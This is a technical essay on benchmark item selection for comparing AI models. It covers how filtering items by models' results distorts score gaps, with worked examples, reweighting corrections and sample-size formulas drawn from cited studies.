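| 3 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 15.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 | 1 |

The gap is widest on items whose difficulty lies midway between the two models' abilities. It shrinks on easier and harder items because both models solve nearly all or nearly none of them.

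The last column doesn't change. The formula sets the logarithm of the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal to a(θ − b). Subtracting B's log-odds from A's cancels the difficulty and leaves a times the difference in ability, a product that equals 1 here. A's odds of success are therefore about 2.7 times B's on every item.

### Change of scale and distortion

A builder who replaces items of difficulty −2 with items of difficulty 1.5 widens the gap from 3 points to 24, although neither model has changed. This is a change of scale that any test of that difficulty would produce, even one built without any model's results. The 24-point gap is accurate for tasks that hard and misleads only readers who apply it to easier tasks.

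A distortion, unlike a change of scale, arises when the compared models' own results decide which items stay. To isolate it, suppose 1,000 items all have difficulty 1.5. Because the items are equally hard, picking out the "hard" ones can't change the scale. A third model, C, has an ability of 1.5 and solves half of them, and chance affects the three models' results independently.

| Items kept | Number | A | B | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
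|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 | 1 |
| C failed | 500 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 | 1 |
| A or B failed | 765 | 50.6% | 18.6% | 32.0 | 1.5 |
| B failed | 622 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 62.2 | infinite |

Selecting items that C failed doesn't change the gap, because C's failures depend only on item difficulty and C's luck, neither of which favours A or B. Selecting items that A or B failed widens it. In this example the widening is all regression toward the mean, so a second run on the kept items would bring the gap back to 24.5 points. With real models, a second run would remove only part of the distortion.

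Benchmark builders can avoid most of the distortion by using outside models or people to measure item difficulty. An outside model can still put related models at a disadvantage, as Phang and colleagues found, but averaging over many outside models reduces this effect. Human ratings and completion times don't depend on any model's results.

Converting two overall scores to log-odds does not reliably undo a change of scale when the items vary in difficulty. On a test with equal numbers of items at difficulties −2 and 1.5, A would score 80.2% and B 66.5%. The log-odds of those scores differ by 0.71, although the two models' log-odds of success differ by 1 on every item.

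### Dropping items that only the weaker model solves

Discrimination also affects the gap. If the items at difficulty 1.5 had a discrimination of 4 instead of 1, A would solve 88% of them and B 12%, a gap of 76 points. High discrimination widens the gap only when the items' difficulty is close to the models' abilities. At difficulty 0, the same discrimination would give a gap of less than 2 points, because both models would be well past the steep part of the curve.

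Estimating discrimination requires results from many models. A cruder method is to drop any item that a weaker model solves and a stronger one fails. In the table of 1,000 items, this removes the 40 that only B solved. A then scores 93.75% and B 87.5%, so the gap rises from 2 to 6.25 points.

This kind of selection guarantees that the model the builder believes is stronger will score higher. A now wins all 60 remaining discordant items, and McNemar's statistic rises from a borderline 4 to 60, which looks overwhelming. If the builder had believed that B was stronger, perhaps because it was larger, the same rule would have removed the 60 items that only A solved, and B would lead by 4.3 points.

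#### How Benchmark² uses such items

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this rule to 15 existing benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They tested 11 models from four families and assumed that within a family the model with more parameters is stronger. This gives ten comparisons per item. A comparison is an inversion if the larger model fails and the smaller one succeeds.

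Qian and colleagues score each item as exp(−12 × share of comparisons inverted) and keep those above 0.15. With ten comparisons, one inversion gives a score of 0.30 and two give 0.09, so an item passes with at most one inversion. About 84% of items pass. They then favour the items that spread the models' scores most, and end up with about 35% of the original items.

The ranking of models on the selected items agreed closely with the full ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.93 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). Rankings from repeated samples of the selected items also agreed with each other more than those from the full set (0.69 against 0.59).

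These results are less impressive when compared with the alternatives that Qian and colleagues tried. A random 35% of the items gave a τ of 0.91. Choosing items of medium difficulty gave 0.93 and spread the scores as widely as their own method. Dropping inverted items without the second filter did not increase the spread by their measure, so the wider gaps probably come mainly from the second filter. The clearest benefit is the more stable ranking, but this is partly a result of the selection rule itself, because once most inversions are removed, a larger model will seldom score below its smaller sibling in any sample.

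The 11 models that define "stronger" are also the main models that Qian and colleagues score. They held out only one family, Qwen2.5-Base, which shares its architecture with one of the families they used. Their average scores give these gaps between the largest model in each family and the next largest:

| Family | Models | Full benchmarks | Selected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 32B over 7B | 15.3 | 35.2 |
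| Llama 3.1 | 70B over 8B | 14.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 72B over 7B | 12.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 | 32B over 8B | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Base (held out) | 32B over 7B | 16.6 | 27.9 |

The gap also grew in the held-out family, by a factor of 1.7, which suggests that much of the widening is a change of scale. It grew more in the other four families, by a factor of about 2 to 3.5, as we would expect if there were also some distortion. One held-out family is not enough to measure the size of that distortion.

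The rule may also affect comparisons between families. Qwen3 8B led Qwen2.5 72B by 0.9 points on the full benchmarks but trailed it by 6.4 on the selected items. An item that Qwen3 8B solves counts as an inversion if a larger model in its family fails it. Qwen2.5 72B is the largest in its family, so none of its successes can count as inversions. This difference favors Qwen2.5 72B, though the published averages can't show whether it caused the reversal.

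#### Whether the dropped items are faulty

The argument for dropping such items is that many are faulty. If a large model fails a question that a smaller model from the same family gets right, the answer key may be wrong. Two studies of many more models give this some support.

Land and Bikel used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each item, they tested which of two curves fitted the results better, one on which the ablest models always match the answer key or one on which they never do. The second curve fitted better for 874 of about 19,000 items. Of those, 81% had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the other items. For one faulty item, the answer marked correct was that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

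GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements by combining the verdicts of several strong models. This could inflate the 81%, because the method flags items on which strong models disagree with the answer key. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flagged items that models tended to get right when they got other items wrong. Human reviewers then examined the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the worst benchmark, 84% of these were faulty. Some of the faults were in the marking. For one arithmetic question with prices in dollars and cents, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

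Both studies used results from dozens of models to look for items on which weaker models did better than stronger ones. One or two such inversions among ten comparisons is much weaker evidence that an item is flawed. About 14% of the time, a model of ability 1 will solve a sound item of difficulty 1.5 that a model of ability 2 fails. In Benchmark², roughly 42% of items had at least one inversion. Land and Bikel flagged under 5% of theirs, though on different benchmarks.

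*BenchBench* (2026) studied test questions written by AI models. Some had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker models did better on them than stronger ones. The study tested whether models that wrote more of these questions also wrote more questions in which human raters found fatal flaws. The correlation was 0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 1.00. The raters found only five fatal flaws in 146 questions, too few to show whether the two are related.

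Weaker models can also outscore stronger ones on an item because of what it measures. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities. One benchmark, WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and models score higher for failing to provide it. Models with better general reasoning scored lower on it (a correlation of −0.89). If a builder dropped the items on which weaker models did better, little of that test would remain.

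Whether such an item is bad therefore depends on the purpose of the test. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts an item as bad if it draws on skills outside the intended one, even if its answer key is correct. Truong and colleagues point out that sound items can correlate negatively when a test covers several abilities. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and having experts review flagged items. Benchmark² drops items automatically using results from 11 models, nine of them built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

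### Shorter benchmarks for agents

Another reason to choose items from pooled results is to save money. Agents are expensive to test because they take many steps and use tools on each task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163, and a maximum of $1,600, to run one agent on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the software-engineering test.

Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from item response theory, in which the information a result gives about an agent's ability is p(1 − p) when discrimination is 1 and p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.0099 when it is 99%. One task that the agent has a 50% chance of solving is therefore as informative as about 25 tasks that it has a 99% chance of solving.

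The same is true of tasks an agent almost always fails. When Ndzomga used only the hardest tasks, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.64. Strong filtering with AFLite had a similar problem.

#### Rankings

Using only the middle band cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on seven benchmarks, and the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.94. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in the band, too few for the method to work.

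Ndzomga set each agent aside, chose the tasks using the other agents' results, and then tested that agent on them. This removes the distortion that comes from choosing tasks using a model's own results. The change of scale does no harm if only the ranking matters.

Random subsets of the same size averaged about 0.88 on those seven benchmarks. The middle band mainly protects against an unlucky draw, since individual random subsets fell as low as 0.54. On one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the two methods tied at 0.98. DatologyAI's *DatBench*, which presents a shortened set of tests for models that handle images, argues that even random subsets can quickly reach a high rank correlation, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the items were well chosen.

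The middle band also has to be updated as agents improve. Tasks that half of them used to solve become easy, and the builder has to run the full benchmark again to find replacements.

#### Scores

A subset that preserves the order of two agents can still give a very different gap. For example, suppose one benchmark of 100 tasks has 50 that both agents solve, 30 that neither solves and 20 of medium difficulty, while another has 10 that both solve, 10 that neither solves and 80 of medium difficulty. If agent A solves 60% of the medium tasks in each benchmark and agent B solves 40%, A leads by 4 percentage points on the first and 16 on the second.

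| | A | B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium tasks in either benchmark | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| All tasks, first benchmark | 62% | 58% | 4 |
| All tasks, second benchmark | 58% | 42% | 16 |

Readers can't tell from the score on the medium tasks how many other tasks there are or how the agents do on them. A builder can try to estimate this from earlier agents' results, and Ndzomga fitted a regression to predict full scores from the chosen tasks. When he held out one agent at a time, the best method for each benchmark explained on average 90% of the variation in full scores. When he held out a random fifth of the agents, this fell to 54%, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.90.

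An agent's results depend on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. A new scaffold can change which tasks are easy, making predictions based on older agents inaccurate. Ndzomga recommends publishing only the rankings from a shortened benchmark, not the raw scores.

Johnson and Helm (2026) show in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* that raw scores can be misleading when tasks are selected adaptively. They used each agent's results so far to choose its next task, looking for the one that would reveal most about the agent, which is usually one it has about an even chance of solving. Strong agents therefore get harder tasks than weak agents, so their raw scores tend to move closer together.

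| Estimate from 20 tasks | Average error on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (points) | Average error on SWE-bench Verified (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, random tasks | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Raw score, adaptive tasks | 13.2 | 7.2 |
| Item response theory, adaptive tasks | 3.9 | 3.4 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the raw adaptive score was only slightly more accurate than guessing the average score of the other systems, which ignores the agent's own results and had an error of 15.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it was slightly more accurate than the score on a random sample of tasks. A statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty was far more accurate on both benchmarks.

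Even with such a model, the selected tasks must vary in difficulty. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, selected 10% of the tasks from each of four versions of SWE-bench. When they chose the most informative tasks overall, their predictions of full scores were off by 17.6 points on average. Choosing the most informative tasks within each difficulty band reduced the error to 4.1 points. They explain that the first method tends to pick tasks that are too hard and too similar. The problem was barely visible in the rank correlation, which was 0.94 for the first method and 0.97 for the second.

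Ai2 found that a plain average score was slightly better than its own method at predicting how models would rank on randomly held-out items. Its method was better at predicting individual answers. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a prediction based on the average score alone.

### PSN-IRT and human preferences

Researchers may also choose a subset to rank models better than the full benchmark does. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces a method called PSN-IRT. One neural network estimates each model's ability, and another estimates each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and feasibility. The guessing rate sets a floor on the chance of success, and feasibility sets a ceiling for even the most capable model.

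Zhou and colleagues fitted PSN-IRT to the results of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and selected the 1,000 items most informative about the models' abilities. To check the selection, they compared the resulting model ranking with a ranking drawn from two public leaderboards, Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

Among the strong models, Kendall's τ with the human ranking rose from 0.24 on all items to 0.90 on the selected ones. These values correspond to seven models, or 21 pairs, of which the full set ordered 13 as the human voters did and the selected set ordered 20. When Zhou and colleagues included weaker models, τ rose only from 0.64 to 0.69, or from 37 to 38 matching pairs out of 45.

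This is a better check than comparing the subset with the full benchmark, because people's votes played no part in choosing the items. But only seven models were ranked, and all were among the 12 whose results had determined the items' properties. Zhou and colleagues also compared several selection rules, and the others did much worse among the strong models. Testing new models would show whether the improvement holds for them. People's votes also reflect things such as style, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a ranking by correct answers has become more accurate.

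The selection raised the standard deviation of scores among the strong models from about 3 points to 5.5, but lowered it from about 21 points to 6 when the weaker models were included. Choosing the 1,000 most discriminating items instead left no measurable spread among the strong models. Those items separated strong models from weak ones, but their curves were not steep enough over the strong models' range of ability to separate those models from one another.

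### SMART filtering

An earlier method drops items that are easy for every model in a panel. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, ran seven leading open models on three multiple-choice tests. They removed all but a random tenth of the items that all seven answered correctly with more than 80% confidence. They also removed items that all seven could answer confidently without seeing the question, and thinned out near-duplicates. Together, these steps cut ARC, a science test, by 69%.

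The order of 29 models barely changed on any of the three tests, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.95. The gaps changed much more, and six of the seven filter models were among those that Gupta and colleagues scored. On ARC, the results included these:

| Comparison | All items | Filtered items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B over DBRX | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B over Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| DBRX over Llama-3-8B | 2.2 | 1.1 |

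Qwen2-72B and DBRX were both on the panel, so both had solved every item that the filter removed as easy. The gap between their scores should therefore grow roughly in inverse proportion to the share of items kept. Dividing the original gap of 3.4 points by the 31% of items kept gives about 11 points, close to the 9.8 that Gupta and colleagues measured.

Llama-3-8B, which was not on the panel, had probably failed some of the items that were easy for all seven panel models, and the filter removed most of those failures. This would explain why DBRX's lead over Llama-3-8B halved while Qwen2-72B's lead over DBRX nearly tripled.

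## Recovering the gap in the full pool from a selected sample

The SMART filter kept a random tenth of the questions that were easy for all seven panel models, so counting each of those it kept ten times can undo that step. This would not work for the items that every panel model could answer without seeing the question, because Gupta and colleagues removed all of them.

### Counting each item by its chance of selection

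Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. If a builder kept item i with probability πᵢ, then each kept item counts 1/πᵢ times:

estimated pool gap = (1/N) × Σ dᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of items in the pool, and the sum covers only the kept items. The score difference dᵢ is +1 if only A solved the item, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. An item with a 10% chance of being kept appears in about one sample in ten and counts ten times there, so it counts once on average. The estimate is therefore right on average for any set of probabilities, as long as none is zero. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general version in 1952.

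Suppose a builder keeps all 100 discordant items from the table of 1,000, plus a random tenth of the 900 on which the models agree. On average, those 90 will include 84 that both models solved and 6 that neither did. A scores 75.8% on the 190 items and B scores 65.3%, a gap of 10.5 points. If the builder counts each of the 90 items ten times, A has 900 correct answers out of 1,000 and B has 880, as in the pool.

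Dropping the items on which the models agree gives those items a selection probability of zero, but the gap in the full pool can still be recovered because each of them would have added zero to the sum. Multiplying the 20-point gap on the discordant items by the 10% disagreement rate gives that gap, 2 points. The models' accuracies on the full pool can't be recovered, because they also depend on the agreed items.

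The same correction works when two different answers can both be wrong. Suppose the models' answers differ on 150 items: the 100 discordant ones and 50 that both models got wrong in different ways. The gap on these items is 20/150, or 13.3 points. Multiplying by 15%, the share of items selected, again gives 2 points, without anyone having to mark the other 850 items.

### Restoring the pool's mix of difficulty

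Builders who want a harder test usually change its mix of easy and hard items. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, describe how to reverse this. They divide the items into difficulty bands and write a model's accuracy as a weighted sum:

accuracy = Σ (share of items in band h) × (accuracy in band h)

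If the harder test has changed only the shares, an evaluator can measure accuracy in each band on the harder test and then put back the pool's shares. For example, a pool might have three bands:

| | Share of pool | A | B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 70% | 99% | 98.5% | 0.5 |
| Medium items | 20% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Hard items | 10% | 40% | 28% | 12 |
| Whole pool | 100% | 90.3% | 87.75% | 2.55 |
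| Equal weight for each band | | 74.7% | 68.8% | 5.8 |

A test made only of hard items would give a gap of 12 points, and a test with 300 items from each band would give a gap of 5.8 points. An evaluator who knows each band's share of the pool can recover the full pool's gap from the second test by weighting each band's gap by that share: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.55 points. The first test doesn't allow this calculation because it has no items from the other two bands.

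Taking 300 items from each band and reweighting them can estimate the pool gap more precisely than drawing 900 items at random. If the two models' errors are independent within each band, the standard error is about 0.97 points for the banded sample and 1.16 for the random one. A random sample would need nearly 1,300 items to be as precise as the banded one. The random sample is less precise because about 630 of its 900 items come from the easy band, where the models hardly ever differ.

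The right weights depend on the target population. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, suggest spreading the weight evenly over the difficulty scale when the target's difficulty distribution is unknown. They prove that this is the safest choice if the gap might be concentrated anywhere on the scale. It is a sensible default, but it doesn't estimate the pool gap. In the three-band example, equal weights give a gap more than twice as large as the pool's.

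Sun and colleagues also give a limit, L × W, on the difference between a benchmark's gap and the target's gap. Difficulty is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty, and W is the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along the scale to match the target's distribution. If L is 20 points and W is 0.1, the error is at most 2 points, so a target gap of more than 2 points can't change sign. Of the 25 benchmarks they analysed, 10 were at least 0.1 away from an even spread.

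### Which items represent each band

Reweighting works only if the items kept from a band are like the band as a whole. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues state as a proposition that if two samples are drawn with the same relative probabilities for the items within each band, a model's expected accuracy in each band is the same in both. They call a harder test "recoverable" if it meets this condition. A builder can meet it by drawing at random within each band, however many items come from each. A test usually isn't recoverable if its builder wrote or picked the hard items in a special way.

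They tested this on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They rated each image's difficulty by its average error rate across a collection of earlier models and divided the scale into five bands.

For each dataset, they set aside a quarter of the images as the original set. They then built a harder set, in which half the images came from the original distribution and half were the hardest of the remaining three-quarters. In another version, they took equal numbers of hard images from each class, such as each type of clothing. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, and a simpler network on each harder set. They measured both networks' accuracy on the harder set and the original set, and compared the accuracy on the original set with an estimate from the bands.

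On CIFAR10, the simple network scored 26.6% on the first harder set and 33.8% on the original set. The estimate was 33.6%. Subtracting the simple network's average scores from the convolutional network's shows what happens to the gap:

| Hard images added | Gap on harder set | Gap on original set | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hardest | 26.9 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, hardest | 22.9 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
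| CIFAR10, hardest | 42.5 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, hardest in each class | 17.2 | 14.7 | 11.7 |

Reweighting removed nearly all of the distortion in the first two rows, and there was almost none to remove in the third. In the last row it overcorrected, leaving the estimated gap slightly further from the true gap than the uncorrected one was. The simple network's estimated accuracy was 78.8%, but its actual accuracy was 75.0%.

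Mehrbakhsh and colleagues suggest that balancing the classes caused this error. If one type of clothing makes up most of the hard images in the original set, a balanced sample contains too few of them, so its hard band no longer represents the hard images in the original set. The same balancing did little harm on MNIST, so a benchmark builder can't easily predict how much departing from random selection will matter.

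### Items with no chance of selection

Weights can't make up for a group that is entirely missing from the sample. Suppose a builder drops the easy band in the three-band example. The medium and hard bands contribute 2.2 points to the pool gap. Even if we know that both models solve at least 95% of the easy items, the gap in that band could be anywhere from −5 to +5 points. The pool gap could then range from −1.3 to +5.7 points, so we can't be sure which model is better.

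Running the models repeatedly on the remaining items doesn't help. Sun and colleagues prove this for a model that improves only within a narrow range of difficulty. If a benchmark has no items across a stretch of difficulty at least as wide as that range, the improvement may fall entirely inside that stretch, and no number of repeated runs will detect it.

Humanity's Last Exam has this problem on a large scale. Its organisers dropped the questions the filter models could solve, so no weighting of the final set can recover the gap between models on all the questions contributors tried. A random sample of the rejected questions would have made it possible to estimate that gap, much as Ovcharov's did for his Ukrainian bank.

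### An unknown selection rule

Evaluators who don't know how a builder chose the items might estimate each item's chance of selection from features they can see, such as its subject or difficulty. A correction based on these estimates accounts only for the part of the selection that those features explain.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula that makes the limitation clear. Applied to the gap between two models, it is

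gap on kept items − gap in pool = Cov(d, k) / share kept

where d is the score difference on an item, k is 1 if the builder kept the item and 0 otherwise, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. In the earlier example in which a builder dropped 800 of the items that both models solved, the covariance is 0.016 and the share kept is 0.2. Dividing gives 0.08, or 8 points, which is the difference between the gap of 10 and the gap of 2.

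The covariance is the sum of two parts, one from differences between difficulty bands and one from selection within them. Reweighting the bands can correct for only the first, because it doesn't change which items represent each band.

Pan and Pan measured both parts in a study of whether language models use the reasoning they write down. They altered a step in a model's reasoning on arithmetic problems and checked whether its answer changed as it should. Researchers sometimes run this check only on problems the model originally answered correctly. For GLM-5.3, that restriction raised the measured rate of expected answer changes by 7.4 points compared with using all 1,000 problems. Differences in difficulty, measured by the number of operations that could be altered, accounted for 42.8% of this increase. Across the four models tested, the share ranged from 21.9% to 42.8%, so most of the effect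 occurred within groups of problems that looked equally difficult.

A medical simulation in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) had a similar result. Whether a patient received a diagnostic test depended on two factors, but the prediction model was given only one. Weighting patients by their probability of being tested, as estimated from that one factor, did not improve the model's predictions. Weighting by the true probabilities, which reflected both factors, brought the model's ranking of patients back above chance, with an AUC of 0.638.

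### Selection by one of the compared models

Difficulty bands are especially unreliable when the items were selected using the results of one of the models being compared. Two items may be equally hard for models on average, but if model B failed one and solved the other, they aren't equally hard for B.

Suppose a builder keeps only B's failures from each band in the three-band example, and the two models' errors are independent within bands. A still solves 99%, 85% and 40% of the kept items, while B's recorded score is zero in each band. Reweighting the bands to their shares of the full pool gives A 90.3% and B 0%, so the "recovered" gap is 90.3 points instead of 2.55, even though the bands and their shares are correct. Testing B again would correct only for the failures that were due to chance.

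The builder can recover the full-pool gap if they also keep some of B's successes at a known rate. In the table of 1,000 items, a builder might keep all 120 of B's failures and a random tenth of its 880 successes. On average, those 88 successes include 84 items that A also solved and 4 that it did not. A then scores 69.2% on the 208 items and B scores 42.3%, a gap of 26.9 points. Giving each of the 88 items a weight of ten when scoring both models restores the full-pool scores of 90% for A and 88% for B.

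This estimate is right on average but imprecise. The four items that only B solved stand in for 40, so one more or fewer in the sample changes the estimated gap by a point. The standard error is about 1.9 points. A simple random sample of 208 items from the pool would have a standard error of just under 2 points, so the builder gained very little by finding B's failures.

### Active comparison of two models

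Researchers can also plan the weighting before they choose the items. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, start with a large pool of unmarked items and a limited budget for marking. Their method, which they call active comparison, works like this:

1. Run both models on every item in the pool.
2. Give each item a probability of selection, with higher probabilities for items that are more likely to reveal a difference.
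3. Draw items with those probabilities and have people supply the right answers.
4. Divide each result by the item's probability of selection, and use the weighted results to estimate the gap and test whether it could be due to chance.

The best selection probabilities are proportional to the square root of the expected value of (d − gap)², where d is the difference in score on the item. For questions with two possible answers and a gap of 2 points, an item the models disagree on is then about 50 times as likely to be drawn as one they agree on. Nobody knows the gap or the right answers in advance, so Sawade and colleagues estimate both from the models' stated confidence. Bad estimates make the method less efficient, but the weighted result still approaches the true gap as more items are drawn, provided every item in the pool has some chance of selection.

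The method was tested on spam filtering, object recognition and two tasks that involve predicting a number. When comparing two models, it needed 70% to 90% fewer marked items than random sampling to identify the better one equally reliably. When the models were equally good, it produced no more false alarms than random sampling. A simpler version that samples only items on which the models disagree did almost as well.

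Sawade and colleagues note that their method measures the models' relative performance and may not give a precise score for either model. A benchmark builder who wants precise estimates of both the gap and each model's score needs to use some of the budget on items where the models agree.

### Active testing of a single model

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) estimates one model's average error from a weighted sample of items. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts the tested model's error on each item, and items with larger predicted errors are more likely to be selected. Without weights, this selection would make the tested model look worse than it is.

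Their weights allow for the fact that the pool shrinks as they draw items from it. If there are N items in the pool and M to be marked, and the mth draw selected its item with probability q, the weight of that item is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. On the first of 100 draws from a pool of 1,000, an item gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be drawn as under random selection, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely.

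On two simpler image datasets, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labeled items as random sampling to estimate the error equally well. On a harder one, CIFAR-100, they needed about half as many. But for one image classifier, trained on only 250 images, uncertainty predicted mistakes poorly, and using it to choose items gave worse estimates than random sampling.

### What large weights cost

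An overconfident surrogate may give a very low sampling probability to an item that the tested model gets wrong. If that item is drawn, its very large weight can dominate the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but any single estimate may be far off.

Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum selection probability for every item, and Turrin and colleagues do the same when choosing prompts to annotate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the variance of its estimate that is inversely proportional to the smallest selection probability, so a minimum ten times lower raises that limit tenfold. Its method mixes in a small amount of random selection to keep every probability above zero. It also uses another model's predicted answers for the whole pool to reduce the variance further without biasing the result.

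Active testing can also work for language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used versions of Llama 2 as surrogates on four text-classification tasks. Their estimates typically had 32% less error than estimates from random sampling, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters could choose items for a model with 70 billion.

The method failed when the larger surrogate was used to test the larger model on film reviews. On inspection, 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss for the tested model had the wrong label. A strong surrogate is confident about such reviews, so they have little chance of being selected and get a large weight when they are. Removing the reviews with the highest losses solved the problem, but this is another selection on the outcome, and it will also have removed some correctly labelled reviews that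 the model got wrong.

Item-by-item weights have been less successful when models write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to four such benchmarks, but it did not beat random sampling on any of them. They attribute this to large weights on items where the surrogate and the tested model differed in confidence.

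They solved this by going back to bands. A small model answered each question ten times, and they sorted the questions into five bands by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They marked more questions in the bands where they expected results to vary most, but chose at random within each band and weighted the bands by size. All the questions in a band have the same weight, so one surprising answer can't distort the estimate as badly. On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer marked answers than random sampling for the same precision. The saving is much smaller than those in the earlier image experiments, but the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bands, as long as the evaluator marks at least one question from each.

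## What an unfiltered or stratified comparison would have to show

Designing a benchmark from the start to measure the gap between two models is easier than reconstructing that gap from a filtered set. The simplest plan is to draw items at random and keep all of them. A stratified plan samples separately from groups of items, such as difficulty bands. It takes more preparation but can estimate the gap more precisely with the same number of items.

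### The unfiltered design

1. Write down the target population, including what it leaves out. "Month-end reconciliations at US companies with fewer than 500 employees" is specific enough for someone else to collect more examples. "Hard accounting tasks" isn't.
2. Draw items at random from a list of such tasks before running any model on them. If no list exists, set quotas from outside information, as GDPval did with occupations, and ask the writers not to try their questions on a model.
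3. Have reviewers check the questions and answer keys without seeing any model's results. They can discard faulty items at this stage.
4. Run both models on every item with the same settings, more than once if the budget allows.
5. Mark every answer, including those on which the models agree.
6. Publish the four counts (both right, only A right, only B right, neither right), the gap and its 95% interval.

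The interval for the gap should be calculated from the differences on individual items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. It shows that comparing two models question by question gives a narrower interval than comparing their averages, as long as the models tend to get the same questions wrong. In the table of 1,000 items, the question-by-question comparison gives a standard error of 1.0 points for the gap. Treating the two averages as independent gives 1.4 points, and the builder would need about twice as many items to bring that down to 1.0.

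The standard error needs a correction when items are related. If ten questions concern the same document, a model that misreads it may fail all ten, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage.

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy separately from disagreement. They had four language models classify 1,260 public comments on a proposed US food-assistance rule. They sampled and labelled 150 comments to measure how often each model correctly identified support or opposition, and the models averaged between 92.7% and 95.6%. They also sorted all the comments into four types, from full agreement between the models to disagreement about support or opposition, and chose 40, balanced across the types, to examine closely how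 models and a person label the same text. The models would probably have looked less accurate and further apart if the researchers had measured accuracy on those 40, because they picked a quarter of them for disagreement about support or opposition.

### How many items it takes

For items marked right or wrong, with one attempt per model, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

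Here δ is the gap to be detected and d is the disagreement rate, both as fractions. If the builder accepts a 5% chance of finding a gap between equally good models, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ if it exists (the test's power), z₂ is 0.84. The first factor is then about 7.85.

With 10% disagreement, detecting a 2-point gap takes 7.85 × (0.1 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,950 items. A 1-point gap takes about 7,800, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

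| Disagreement rate | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 930 |

Many benchmarks are much smaller than this. If two models disagree on 10% of items, a random sample of 1,000 items would detect a 2-point gap between them only about half the time.

A benchmark builder has to guess the disagreement rate before running the models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. For two models with similar accuracy p, the variance of the item-by-item difference is usually close to p(1 − p). That is 9% for models that score about 90% and 25% for models that score about 50%, so the harder test needs more items to detect a gap of the same size, although the gap may be wider.

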